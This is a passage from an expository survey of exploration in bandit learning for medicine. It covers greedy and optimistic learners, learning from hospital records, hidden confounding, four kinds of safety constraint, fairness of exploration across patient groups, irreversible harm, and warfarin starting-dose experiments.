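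The second half of that theorem offers limited reassurance about greedy choice, because the problems it covers never needed exploration. Without decoys, knowing the true reward of an inferior action is enough to identify it as inferior, as when two treatments' success rates add up to a known total. Any algorithm then succeeds if it stops taking actions that it has confidently identified as inferior. When a decoy exists, the probability of locking on may still be very small, since the proven lower bound on that probability is tiny.

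People may not supply the exploration that a learner leaves out, even when they have a selfish reason to explore, like a patient who tries two painkillers in turn and keeps the better one. Banihashem and colleagues modelled a sequence of people who each make a few decisions, see everybody's earlier results and plan only for their own benefit. With two options and yes/no rewards, the group still gives up on the better option with positive probability, for any fixed number of decisions per person. The same is true of people who count only their worst outcome, such as users of a driving assistant who above all don't want to crash. Banihashem and colleagues conclude that somebody outside the group has to drive exploration.

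Over a fixed number of patients, a modified greedy learner does much better. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, add imaginary patients to each treatment's record, so that a treatment with $S$ real successes in $N$ tries gets the score

$$\frac{S+\alpha}{N+\beta}$$

With $\alpha = \beta$, every imaginary patient is a success, so a treatment needs many real failures before its score falls below the other's. Regret then has two parts. The first comes from runs that get stuck on the wrong treatment. The loss in such a run is proportional to $T$, but the probability of one falls exponentially as $\alpha$ grows. The second comes from using both treatments for longer at the start, and it rises with $\alpha$.

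For survival rates of 0.90 and 0.85, 100,000 patients and $\alpha=\beta$, their first-order formula gives a regret of about $2500\,e^{-0.111\alpha} + 0.1\alpha$. This is lowest at $\alpha \approx 71$, with a total of eight extra deaths. In a typical run, about 140 patients get the worse treatment before the learner drops it for good, far fewer than 940. In about one run in 5,500, the learner settles on the worse treatment and causes up to 5,000 extra deaths.

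This doesn't contradict Lai and Robbins, because with $\alpha$ fixed the regret eventually grows in proportion to $T$, and their theorem doesn't cover such learners. The value 71 also depends on the survival rates, which nobody knows beforehand. Zhou and colleagues give rules for choosing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ without knowing these rates, and in their simulations learners using the rules matched or beat Thompson sampling. But this method doesn't really avoid exploration, because the 71 imaginary survivors are added to make the learner keep giving both treatments to early patients.

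### Exploring by accident

Contexts change the picture, because a treatment that looks worse on average may still look better for some patients. A greedy learner then gives different treatments to different people, and collects data on all of them without ever going against its own estimates. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that with two treatments and linear rewards this can be enough. Their condition, covariate diversity, is that for some $\lambda_0 > 0$ and every vector $u$,

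$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^\top\,\mathbb{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\big]\Big) \ge \lambda_0$$

Here $X$ is a patient's feature vector and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. If $u$ is the first treatment's estimated weights minus the second's, the patients with $X^\top u \ge 0$ are the ones who would get the first treatment. The condition requires these patients' features to vary in every direction, however wrong the estimates are.

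Each treatment then goes to at least a fixed share of patients, and the error in its weights shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$. The learner can now choose the worse treatment only for patients within about $1/\sqrt{t}$ of the boundary where the two treatments are equally good. If patients aren't concentrated near that boundary, a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{t}$ of them are that close, and each mistake adds at most about $1/\sqrt{t}$ to the loss. So the expected loss in round $t$ is about $1/t$, and the total grows like $\log T$, the slowest rate any algorithm can guarantee for this problem.

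Most clinical models break the condition because they include a constant feature, equal to 1 for every patient. This feature allows a drug to be better or worse for everybody. Some estimates then favour one drug for all patients, so a greedy learner gives nobody the other drug and collects no data on it. In 1,000 simulated problems of 10,000 patients each, greedy choice had the lowest regret of all the algorithms when the condition held. When Bastani and colleagues added a constant feature, the average regret of greedy choice grew in proportion to the number of patients.

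Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, replaced the diversity condition with small random disturbances. In their model an adversary picks every context, and normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is then added to each feature. If all actions share one set of weights, the greedy learner needs no initial data, and its regret is at most about $\sqrt{Td}/\sigma^2$, up to logarithmic factors. At $\sigma = 0.1$, with ten features and 100,000 rounds, that expression equals 100,000, so the guarantee is of little use unless the run is much longer. If each action has its own weights, as separate drugs usually do, the learner also needs a batch of initial observations of every action. Kannan and colleagues prove that without these observations, the learner has a constant probability of linear regret on some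 simple problems.

The success of greedy choice depends heavily on the assumption of linearity. Slivkins and colleagues found that greedy choice succeeds in linear contextual problems if the contexts for each action vary in all directions. It can fail if one action depends on a weight that no other action shares, as a drug with a new mechanism might. If the model assumes only that similar patients respond similarly to similar actions, which is the assumption most doctors would accept, greedy choice can fail in almost all problems, however varied the patients are.

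The broadest test on real data is *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018). It turned more than 500 classification datasets into bandit problems by showing the learner only whether its chosen label was right. An optimistic method that includes LinUCB as a special case did best overall, and plain greedy choice was a close second. Compared with epsilon-greedy on 330 held-out datasets, greedy choice had 54 more significant wins than significant losses.

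However, the ranking depends on how answers are scored. Greedy choice trailed the optimistic method by a net seven datasets when a right answer had a loss of −1 and a wrong one 0, but by 64 when the losses were 0 and 1. It also failed badly on some datasets, and Bietti and colleagues found that it can struggle on small ones. These comparisons use average loss, and one wrong label is usually as bad as another, so they are a poor stand-in for medical decisions.

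Bastani and colleagues looked more closely at four health datasets. Greedy choice did best on two of them, the ones on brain recordings and eye movements. On fetal heart monitoring it got stuck and did not reach the best policy on average. On the fourth, which concerned doses of the blood thinner warfarin, greedy choice had the lowest regret of all the algorithms, but it never gave any patient the high dose. Very few patients needed that dose, so over the patients available, ignoring them added less regret than learning who they were. The researchers note that greedy choice would do poorly if mistakes on high-dose patients counted more heavily than other mistakes, and in practice an underdosed patient is at risk of a clot.

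Bastani and colleagues propose Greedy-First, which starts greedy and tracks how much the data on each treatment vary. If the smallest eigenvalue for any treatment falls below $\lambda_0 t/4$, it switches to a standard exploring algorithm. In the simulations, it never switched when the diversity condition held, and it switched in 69 and 139 of 1,000 runs in the two settings where the condition failed. Greedy-First is a sensible way to explore less, but it also always switches if some treatment is worse for every patient, because it stops collecting data on that treatment. Bastani and colleagues point out that a doctor could then drop the treatment instead of exploring.

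*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) studies "greedy" learners that choose actions at random by design. The learner is penalized, in KL divergence, for departing from a reference policy. It picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\,e^{\eta \hat R(x,a)}$, where $\hat R$ is the estimated reward and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. Even without a bonus for uncertainty, its regret is at most of order $\eta e^{2\eta}\log T \log(NT/\delta)$ for $N$ candidate reward models.

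The proof requires the reference policy to give every action some probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\eta = 2$, an action that the reference policy takes 1% of the time always keeps a probability between 0.14% and 7.4%, however harmful it is. Relaxing the penalty also quickly weakens the bound, as the term $\eta e^{2\eta}$ grows from about 7 at $\eta = 1$ to 110,000 at $\eta = 5$. Wang and colleagues find that explicit optimism has the better guarantee once the penalty is weak. Regret here is measured against the best policy after the penalty, which may be much worse than the best treatment.

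### Why greedy choice is not safe early on

The greedy algorithm of Bastani and colleagues starts with all its weights at zero and breaks ties at random, so it chooses the first patient's treatment at random. It could instead start with a set of initial observations, but each of those also requires treating a patient. Kannan and colleagues explain the moral appeal of greedy choice by noting that it can be repugnant to harm one person today for the sake of hypothetical people later. Their own theorem requires a warm start, however, which involves the same trade-off on a small scale unless older data can supply it.

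After that, the learner does not account for the uncertainty in its estimates. In the three-dose example, dose A had an estimated benefit of 0.70, plus or minus 0.05, based on 400 patients, and dose B had 0.60, plus or minus 0.25, based on 16. The greedy rule picks A, which is also the cautious choice. But if the patients on dose B had done somewhat better by chance, raising its estimate to 0.72 with the same range, the next patient would get dose B, even though its true benefit might be as low as 0.47 and dose A's is almost certainly at least 0.65.

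Like an optimistic learner, a greedy one finds that it has overestimated a drug only by giving it to patients who then do badly. But it has no growing bonus to make it retry a drug it has underestimated, so some of its underestimates also harm patients, who keep getting a worse drug.

The theorems guarantee early patients no more protection than the theorems for optimistic learners do. For example, suppose three features are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, the noise is 0.5, and the weight vectors of the two treatments are a distance of 1 apart. Covariate diversity then holds with $\lambda_0 = 0.1$, and Bastani and colleagues' bound is about $490{,}000 \log T$ plus a constant. This exceeds the largest possible loss until more than eight million patients have been treated. Regret in their simulations was far lower than the bound.

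### Learning from records

Hospitals have years of records, and a learner could study those instead of experimenting. The simplest method is inverse-propensity scoring, which Bietti and colleagues use inside several of their learners. Suppose the doctors gave treatment $a_t$ to patient $t$ with probability $p_t(a_t)$ and saw reward $r_t$. The estimate of what treatment $a$ would have earned is

$$\hat r_t(a) = \frac{r_t}{p_t(a_t)} \text{ if } a = a_t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

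If one in twenty patients got 40 mg, each of their outcomes counts twenty times, once for that patient and nineteen times for similar patients who got something else. The weighted average is unbiased for any treatment with a positive probability, but it is noisy when that probability is small. With 1,000 records and a true recovery rate of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.03 if half the patients got 40 mg and 0.11 if one in twenty did. The doubly robust version reduces the noise by starting from a model's prediction and applying the weights only to the prediction's errors.

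If no doctor ever gave 40 mg to such a patient, the method has no records of that dose to weight. The usual guarantees assume overlap, which means the doctors had a reasonable probability of choosing every treatment that any candidate policy might choose. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) calls this assumption "commonly violated" for rich classes of policies. In medicine, it is usually violated because doctors avoid doses they think are dangerous. The records therefore contain the least data on the actions whose danger a learner would most need to know.

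Pessimism is the main response. The learner ranks policies by the lower end of their confidence range instead of the estimate, so a policy that relies on rare treatments gets a low score. In the three-dose example, the lower ends are 0.65, 0.35 and 0.20, so a pessimistic learner picks dose A, whereas an optimistic one picks dose B. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* credits work from 2025 with showing that pessimism removes the need for overlap across all candidate policies if the probabilities behind the doctors' choices are known. With ordinary records, the analyst has to estimate these probabilities.

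Pessimism is well suited to choosing a policy once from a fixed set of records. When learning continues, it has the same problem as the greedy learner, but worse. Dose A's lower bound rises with every patient while dose B's never changes, so a true benefit of 0.85 for dose B would go undiscovered. The same 2026 paper adds that offline methods for goals other than average reward, such as avoiding the worst outcomes, remain much less developed than their online counterparts.

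Hidden confounding is the other obstacle, and more records do not reduce it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a clinical case in which a doctor's choice depends on the chart and also on impressions that are not recorded there. Suppose half of all patients are frail, which the doctor can see but the records don't show. A strong drug saves 90% of robust patients and 60% of frail ones, and a mild drug saves 85% and 40%, so the strong drug is better for both groups. If doctors give the strong drug to 80% of the frail and 20% of the robust, recorded survival will be 66% on the strong drug and 76% on the mild one, which makes the mild drug look better. Inverse-propensity scoring gives the same wrong answer, because the records show every patient as equally likely to get either drug.

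*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* handles hidden factors with a sensitivity analysis. The analyst sets a limit on how strongly these factors could influence treatment and outcome, then computes the range of policy values consistent with that limit. If the limit is right, a narrow range means that the estimate can be trusted. If the range is wide, new data are needed, and the cleanest way to get them is to assign treatments at random, which is exploration. Estimates based on one hospital's records may also be wrong for another hospital, and *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) addresses this problem together with hidden factors.

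Logged data can still shorten the dangerous early period, which is why SEA, an algorithm for safe exploration, starts from it. How useful the data is depends on how the earlier decisions were made. Bietti and colleagues warn that logs from greedy and optimistic learners are unfit for later offline experiments, because those learners choose without randomness. If a hospital runs a greedy learner for five years to avoid experimenting on its patients, it won't be able to tell from the resulting data whether another policy would have been better.

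### When the best action changes

The minimum of 23 or 940 patients assumes that each treatment's survival rate stays constant. If treatments gain and lose effectiveness, the learner has to keep testing them. As a rough guide, if it discards data older than the last 10,000 patients, the Lai-Robbins formula applied to each block of 10,000 gives about 750 patients on the worse treatment at survival rates of 0.90 and 0.85. Over 100,000 patients, the total is about 7,500 instead of 940, and it grows in proportion to $T$.

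A learner can detect some changes without exploring. If bacteria become resistant to the antibiotic in use, fewer patients recover, and even a greedy learner will detect the change. But the learner can detect that bacteria have lost their resistance to an antibiotic the hospital no longer uses only by giving that antibiotic to patients.

Changing conditions can occasionally help a greedy learner by forcing it off its current choice. Bastani and colleagues mention research on pricing in which shifts in demand make a greedy seller try new prices and so learn enough. They add that the seller's task is easier because every sale gives information about the same demand curve, while a patient's outcome gives information only about the treatment given. Their own theorem assumes that patients are drawn independently from one fixed population. They consider this suitable for trials on non-infectious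 diseases, but in an epidemic both the patients and the pathogen change from month to month.

There is little evidence on how greedy learners perform in changing environments. Bietti and colleagues left such environments out of their 500-dataset comparison because most existing algorithms don't support them and evaluation in them is hard.

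## What makes exploration unsafe, and why regret does not show it

Since most learners have to explore, a hospital needs a way to tell an acceptable experiment from an unsafe one. Researchers studying "safe" bandits use at least four tests, which limit the learner's running total, the expected cost of each action, the cost that actually occurs, or the chance of irreparable harm. A learner can pass one of these tests in every run and still fail the others.

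### Limits on the running total

Kazerouni and colleagues compare the learner with a baseline policy, an existing way of deciding such as standard care. Let $a_i$ be the learner's action in round $i$, $b_i$ the baseline's action, and $r$ the expected reward. Their cumulative baseline constraint is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_{a_i} \ge (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_{b_i} \quad \text{for every } t$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the baseline's reward that the person in charge is willing to lose. Suppose standard care has an expected benefit of 0.70 per patient and $\alpha$ is 0.1. After 1,000 patients, standard care would have earned 700, so the learner must have earned at least 630. It can lose the other 70 in any way it likes, for example by giving 100 patients a treatment that does nothing.

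The constraint protects the earliest patients, who are treated when a standard learner explores most. With these numbers, the learner can't give anybody a useless treatment before the tenth patient. But each patient on standard care adds 0.07 to the loss that the learner may impose on somebody later. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) describes the same effect for cost limits, where a learner with a limit on its total cost can "earn" room for violations in one round and use it in another.

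*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) compares two treatments. One has a benefit of 0.5 and no risk, and the other has a benefit of 1 and a risk of 1, the highest possible. If the average risk must stay below 0.1, the best policy gives the dangerous treatment to a tenth of all patients. Chen and colleagues object that alternating between useless placebos and harmful doses in a clinical trial helps nobody. The dispute is about compensability, meaning whether a good result in one round can make up for a bad one in another.

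### Limits on each action

Under a per-round constraint, the learner cannot use low-cost earlier rounds to offset a costly later one. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, give each action an unknown expected cost as well as an unknown expected reward. With high probability, the expected cost of the chosen action must be at most $\tau$ in every round. They note that the learner must know one safe action in advance, because the constraint applies from the first round, when there are no data.

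The same idea works for rewards. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires each action to earn at least $1-\alpha$ of the baseline's reward. In the example, every patient's treatment would need an expected benefit of at least 0.63, which rules out the 100 useless treatments. Some researchers also use "stage-wise" for constraints on the running total, which makes the term confusing.

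Randomisation can weaken a per-round constraint. In the relaxed version that Pacchiano and colleagues also study, the learner chooses a probability for each action, and only the expected cost in each round has to stay under the limit. In Chen and colleagues' example, a learner could then give every patient the dangerous treatment with probability 0.1. About 100 of 1,000 patients would receive it, even though the learner met the constraint in every round.

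Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety*, deliberately allow this kind of lottery. They argue that safety should hold in every round because each round serves a different person. Suppose a safe action has reward 0, one untried action has an expected reward of 2 and another has −1. A learner may choose between the untried actions with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, because the lottery's expected reward is 0, the same as the safe action's. But two people in three get an action that the learner expects to be worse than the safe one. In their model, one try permanently reveals an action's reward, so this happens only a few times. With noisy outcomes, the learner would have to repeat the lottery on many people.

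Chen and colleagues propose a softer rule that counts, for each round, either the benefit lost against the best safe treatment or the amount by which the risk exceeds the limit, whichever is larger. A large benefit therefore cannot offset excess risk. Their learners still give unsafe treatments to some patients, but the number of these patients grows only like $\log T$.

### Limits on what actually happens

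An expected cost is an average, and half the patients may do worse than average. Dragazis and Pacchiano therefore limit the cost that each patient actually experiences:

$$\mathbb{P}(C_t \le \tau) \ge 1-\delta$$

Suppose the limit is 0.3 and a dose has an expected cost of 0.2, which comfortably satisfies a per-round constraint. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, the cost exceeds the limit for 16% of patients. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the cost exceeds the limit for 37% of patients, and even a dose with an expected cost of zero would exceed it for 16%.

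In their dosing model the dose-response curve $g$ scales the noise as well as the expected cost, so the learner can meet the constraint by cutting the dose. It needs a dose whose value of $g$ satisfies

$$g\left(c + \kappa\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau$$

where $c$ is the expected cost at full dose and $\kappa$ is the scale of the noise. With $c = 0.2$, $\kappa = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $g$ can be at most 0.32. The expected-cost rule would allow the full dose, so the stricter rule gives up about two thirds of the benefit. If the designer knew that the noise was Gaussian, $g$ could be 0.43. The rest of the reduction is the price of not knowing the shape of the noise.

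In Dragazis and Pacchiano's experiments, a learner that limited only the expected cost exceeded the threshold in 13% to 24% of rounds, while their learner, which limited the realised cost, exceeded it in 0.02%. This is strong evidence that the two constraints differ in practice, at least where noise is large. But a realised-cost constraint limits only how often the cost exceeds the threshold, not by how much, so a cost of 0.31 counts the same as a cost of 31.

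### Harm that nothing makes up for

For some harms, the relevant quantity is the chance that they ever happen. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. In their model the payoff $\mu_t$ in a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximise the product

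$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t$$

which is the probability of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe.

A risk that shrinks over time can still make catastrophe almost certain. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in round $t$ is $0.01/\sqrt{t}$. Over 10,000 rounds, the average chance is 0.02% per round, but the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout is only 14%. Over a million rounds, the average falls to 0.002%, and the probability of avoiding catastrophe to about two in a billion. If regret is the sum of the per-round probabilities, it is sublinear here because the average goes to zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead require the total probability of catastrophe, compared with a human mentor's, to go to zero.

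A learner can fail any one of the four tests alone, or several together. Suppose standard care earns 0.70, the learner may lose 10% of this in total, the cost limit is 0.3, and each patient may have at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. The table shows what 1,000 patients might receive. All harms except death are temporary, and a death counts as a cost of 100.

| What the patients receive | Cumulative baseline constraint | Per-round constraint | Realised-cost constraint | Irreparable error |
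|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care for 950, then a useless drug with expected cost 0.5 for 50 | met | broken | broken | avoided |
| A drug with benefit 0.75 and cost 0.2, noise 0.3 | met | met | broken | avoided |
| A drug with benefit 0.60 and cost 0.1, noise 0.05 | broken | met | met | avoided |
| A drug with benefit 0.75 and cost 0.1 that kills one patient in 1,000 | met | met | met | 63% chance of at least one death |

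The lethal drug passes three tests. The deaths add only 0.1 to its expected cost, and 99.9% of patients stay under the limit.

### What regret assumes about losses

Regret adds up losses over rounds, so it is a fair score only if no single loss is too large, later gains can offset earlier losses, and it doesn't matter who bears a loss. These conditions hold well enough for news recommendations, where a reader who sees a dull story loses a few seconds and may get a better story the next day.

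Suppose one learner loses 0.1 in each of 1,000 rounds, and another loses 1 in each of 100 rounds and nothing in the other 900. Both have a regret of 100, so a regret bound of 100 allows both. If each round is a patient, a rule that no patient may lose more than 0.2 would allow the first learner and forbid the second.

Whether this equal score is reasonable depends on what the reward measures. If the reward is the probability of survival, both learners cause 100 extra deaths on average, and someone who cares only about the number of deaths has no reason to prefer either. If it is a symptom score on which 0.1 is a headache and 1 is a stroke, the sum treats ten headaches as equal to one stroke. The theorems assume a reward scale, so they don't help in choosing one.

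The bandit model also builds in part of the second condition. The next context arrives whatever the learner did in the previous round, so a fatal dose affects one term of the sum and the learner continues. This accurately describes the flow of patients through a hospital, even though the death is permanent for the patient.

### Who bears the exploration

*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, because the learner passes over the action it estimates to be best only to benefit those future users. Someone who uses a service every day is also one of its future users and gets some of the benefit, but a patient with a single infection doesn't.

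The burden of exploration can also fall mostly on a small group. In an example from Raghavan and colleagues, travellers have to cross one of two bridges, and 95% of them can reach only the top one. Of the remaining 5%, one in twenty can reach both bridges and the rest can reach only the bottom one. All the regret therefore falls on the 0.25% of travellers who have a choice.

The majority's trips give an optimistic learner plenty of data on the top bridge. Its estimate for the bottom bridge is less certain, so it sends the people with a choice over the bottom bridge. If the top bridge is better by $1/\sqrt{T}$, the minority's regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, whereas it would stay below a constant if the same learner served only the minority. When the bottom bridge is better, the majority's data help the minority. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can come close, in both cases, to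 the better of the two outcomes with and without the majority's data.

The loss in this example is small. Among a million travellers, about 2,500 have a choice and each loses 0.001 by taking a wrong turn, so together they can lose at most 2.5. Raghavan and colleagues prove that extra data from a majority can hurt a minority, but not that the harm is usually large. They also show that the effect nearly vanishes under a greedy learner if the contexts vary enough, a condition that many clinical models do not meet.

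Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, found a more general pattern. Suppose treatments 1, 2 and 3 have average results of 0, 0.5 and 0.7. Group A can receive treatments 1 and 2, and group B can receive treatments 1 and 3. Treatment 1 is worse for everyone, but a learner has to try it to find this out. Each try gives an average result 0.5 worse than the alternative in group A and 0.7 worse in group B, so less is lost by experimenting on group A.

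Baek and Farias prove that under every learner with the lowest possible logarithmic regret, including the standard optimistic rule, the group whose best available treatment is worst has the same regret as if it had learned alone, while the better-off group learns from its results. In their simulation of 3,000 rounds, group B's regret stopped growing after about 200. They then used a bargaining rule that divides the experiments to maximise the product of the two groups' gains from sharing data, and total regret was only 4.7% higher.

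They also applied the theory to records of 5,700 warfarin patients, split into three racial groups. The numbers below are regret divided by $\log T$ over a very long run, calculated from a model fitted to the records.

| Patient group | Each group learns alone | Lowest total regret | Bargaining rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| Total | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

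Under the learner with the lowest total regret, group C bears 90% of the loss and gains little from sharing its data. The bargaining rule lowers group C's regret by about a quarter and raises the total by 1%, from 78.6 to 79.4. The totals alone do not show how differently the two learners treat group C.

### Heaven or Hell

Some losses can't be made up in later rounds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no information about which is which. An untried action might lead to Heaven or to Hell, so the learner can't safely ignore it or try it. The best it can do is guess, and it will be wrong half the time.

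In an ordinary bandit with rewards between 0 and 1 and no noise, not knowing which action is better does little harm. The learner tries each action once, loses at most 1, and uses the better action from then on. Heaven or Hell is hard only because the learner cannot try the other action after its first choice.

Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any error. Plaut and colleagues point out a less obvious form of this assumption, which is to measure regret only against the best the learner could do from its current position. By this measure, a learner in Hell, where all actions are equally bad, makes no further mistakes and counts as successful.

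*Learning When Not to Learn*, by Sarah Liaw and Benjamin Plaut, studies the problem in a contextual bandit. In each round the learner sees an input $x$ and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The existing policy works well on familiar inputs, which lie near the origin, and $\|x\|$ measures how unfamiliar an input is. The reward for committing is positive at the origin and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so committing on a nearly familiar input can do only limited harm.

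Their Theorem 4.1 concerns learners that always commit in the first round, whatever the input. If inputs are independent draws from a distribution whose average distance is infinite, there is a reward function that gives every such learner infinite expected regret. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Let the reward for committing be $1 - L\|x\|$.
2. Abstaining earns 0, so committing on the first input loses at least $L\|x_1\| - 1$.
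3. The average of $\|x_1\|$ is infinite, so the expected loss is infinite too.

The argument also works if the learner commits with some fixed probability or first abstains for a fixed number of rounds. It covers standard algorithms that start by trying every action once.

The result depends almost entirely on the average distance being infinite. Suppose $L = 1$ and, for every $r$ above 1, a share $1/r$ of inputs lies farther than $r$ from the origin. Half the inputs then lie within a distance of 2, but the average distance is infinite. Capping all distances at a million would change only one input in a million and would make the expected loss in the first round about 14.

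Age, blood pressure and laboratory results have physical limits, so a real patient population has a finite average distance. If that average is $D$, the expected loss from committing in any one round is less than $LD$. Liaw and Plaut accept that exploration without regard to risk remains valid for regret when expected rewards have a lower limit. Their theorem therefore shows that regret guarantees depend on such a limit, not that a standard dosing algorithm would have infinite regret. However, $LD$ could still be far more than any patient should risk.

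Theorem 4.2 concerns the opposite situation, in which caution doesn't help either. Every input now lies at distance exactly $T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Liaw and Plaut prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear regret:

1. Flip a coin to choose between two reward functions. Under one, committing always earns 1. Under the other, it earns $1 - LT$.
2. Abstaining reveals nothing, so until the learner first commits, its behaviour can't depend on the coin.
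3. If it ever commits, it has a one-half chance of losing $LT - 1$, so the expected loss is at least $(LT-1)/2$.
4. If it never commits, it has a one-half chance of having missed a reward of 1 in every round, so the expected loss is $T/2$.

Both losses grow in proportion to $T$. With 10,000 rounds and $L = 1$, a single wrong commitment leads to a loss of 9,999, about the same as abstaining in every round when committing would have been right.

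This theorem also makes the unusual assumption that the inputs get less familiar as the run gets longer. For any fixed distribution of inputs, Liaw and Plaut give a cautious algorithm that achieves sublinear regret by abstaining when an input is too unfamiliar. Their model captures very large losses well but, as they admit, it can't represent a harm that stays irreparable however long the learner runs. A loss of 9,999 ruins a run of 10,000 rounds, but over a billion rounds it adds only 0.00001 to the average loss.

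### Writing the harm into the reward

Including harm in the reward partly answers the objection to regret, because a standard learner does not account for any harm that isn't in its reward. If a death scores −1,000, a learner with low regret will learn to avoid deaths.

But the penalty makes the guarantee much weaker. The regret bound that Kazerouni and colleagues use is proportional to the size of the weights and the noise, so if rewards span about 1,000 units instead of 1, and both quantities grow to match, the bound is 1,000 times as large. The average loss it allows shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the learner needs about a million times as many rounds to reach the same guarantee. In the earlier example with ten features, the allowed average loss fell to 0.05 after a little more than 50 million rounds. With the penalty, this takes about 190 trillion rounds, which is more than a million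 times as many because the logarithms in the bound also grow.

The penalty also widens the range around each estimate. In the three-dose example, 16 patients were enough to narrow dose B's range to plus or minus 0.25. If the noise is 1,000 times as large, this takes 16 million patients, so a correctly calibrated optimistic learner would explore for much longer. Capping every upper bound at 1, the highest possible reward, would not prevent this, because doses with little data would stay at the cap and the learner would still favour them.

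These are worst-case figures, and some harms are much easier to detect. If a drug kills everybody who takes it, one death is enough to identify it. The learner loses about 1,000 once, which adds only 0.001 to its average loss over a million rounds, an excellent result when measured by regret.

If the drug kills one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 patients have to take it before the learner has a 95% chance of seeing at least one death. The penalty changes what the learner does after a death, but without outside information the learner can only find out which drug is responsible by giving it to patients.

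A finite penalty also lets small benefits to many patients offset a death. At −1,000 per death, a drug that improves every patient's score by 0.01 offsets one death for every 100,000 patients. An infinite penalty doesn't solve this, because every option, including no treatment, carries some risk of death. All of them would have an expected score of minus infinity, and the learner couldn't rank them.

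The product of payoffs that Plaut, Zhu and Russell use avoids this problem. Maximising it is the same as maximising the sum of the payoffs' logarithms. A 0.1% risk of catastrophe then lowers the sum by about 0.001, and only a certain catastrophe makes it negative infinity, so the learner can still compare small risks. But in their model the learner never observes the payoffs. They point out that in the real world one sees whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

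## Exploration on patients: dosing, clinical trials and health apps

A hospital most needs to know how many patients would do worse than under ordinary care before a learner performed as well as the doctors, and no regret theorem gives that number. Researchers have estimated it for warfarin, the most widely used oral blood thinner, by running learners on real patients' records.

### Starting doses of warfarin

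The correct dose of warfarin differs up to tenfold between patients. Too low a dose can lead to a stroke and too high a dose to internal bleeding, and badly chosen doses cause nearly 43,000 emergency visits a year in the United States. Doctors start patients on 5 mg a day and adjust the dose over a few weeks while monitoring the blood. Bastani and Bayati, in *Online Decision-Making with High-Dimensional Covariates*, tested whether a contextual bandit could pick a better starting dose.

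Their records cover 5,528 patients whose correct dose the doctors eventually found. Researchers can therefore score any warfarin dose a learner chooses, which is rare. For most treatments, nobody knows how a patient would have done on the alternative. *A Contextual-Bandit-Based Approach for Informed Decision-Making in Clinical Trials*, which tested a learner on existing trial data, had to use a model to fill in the missing outcomes.

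Bastani and Bayati sorted the doses into low (under 3 mg a day, correct for 33% of patients), medium (3 to 7 mg, 54%) and high (over 7 mg, 13%). Each patient had 93 features, including age, weight, other drugs and variants of two genes that help predict the right dose. The reward was 0 for the correct dose and −1 for a wrong one. They ran every learner on ten random orderings of the patients and gave it feedback only on whether the dose it picked was right. They compared the learners with the doctors' rule of starting everybody on the medium dose.

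They tested four learners. The LASSO Bandit, their own algorithm, fits a regression that sets the weights of most features to zero and admits more features as data accumulate. The OLS Bandit uses ordinary regression instead. OFUL-LS is the optimistic learner of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, and OFUL-EG is a variant of it for problems in which most features are irrelevant. Their average accuracy compared with the doctors' rule as follows:

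| Patients seen | LASSO Bandit | OLS Bandit | OFUL-LS and OFUL-EG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | worse | worse | worse |
| 200 to 1,500 | better | worse | worse |
| 1,500 to 5,000 | better | better | worse |

After 5,000 patients, the optimistic learners still did worse than a rule that ignores everything about the patient. This does not contradict their near-optimal regret guarantee. With 93 features and separate weights for each of the three doses, the learner has $d = 279$ weights to estimate, so $d\sqrt{T}$ for 5,000 patients is about 19,700, while a learner that got every dose wrong would have a total loss of only 5,000.

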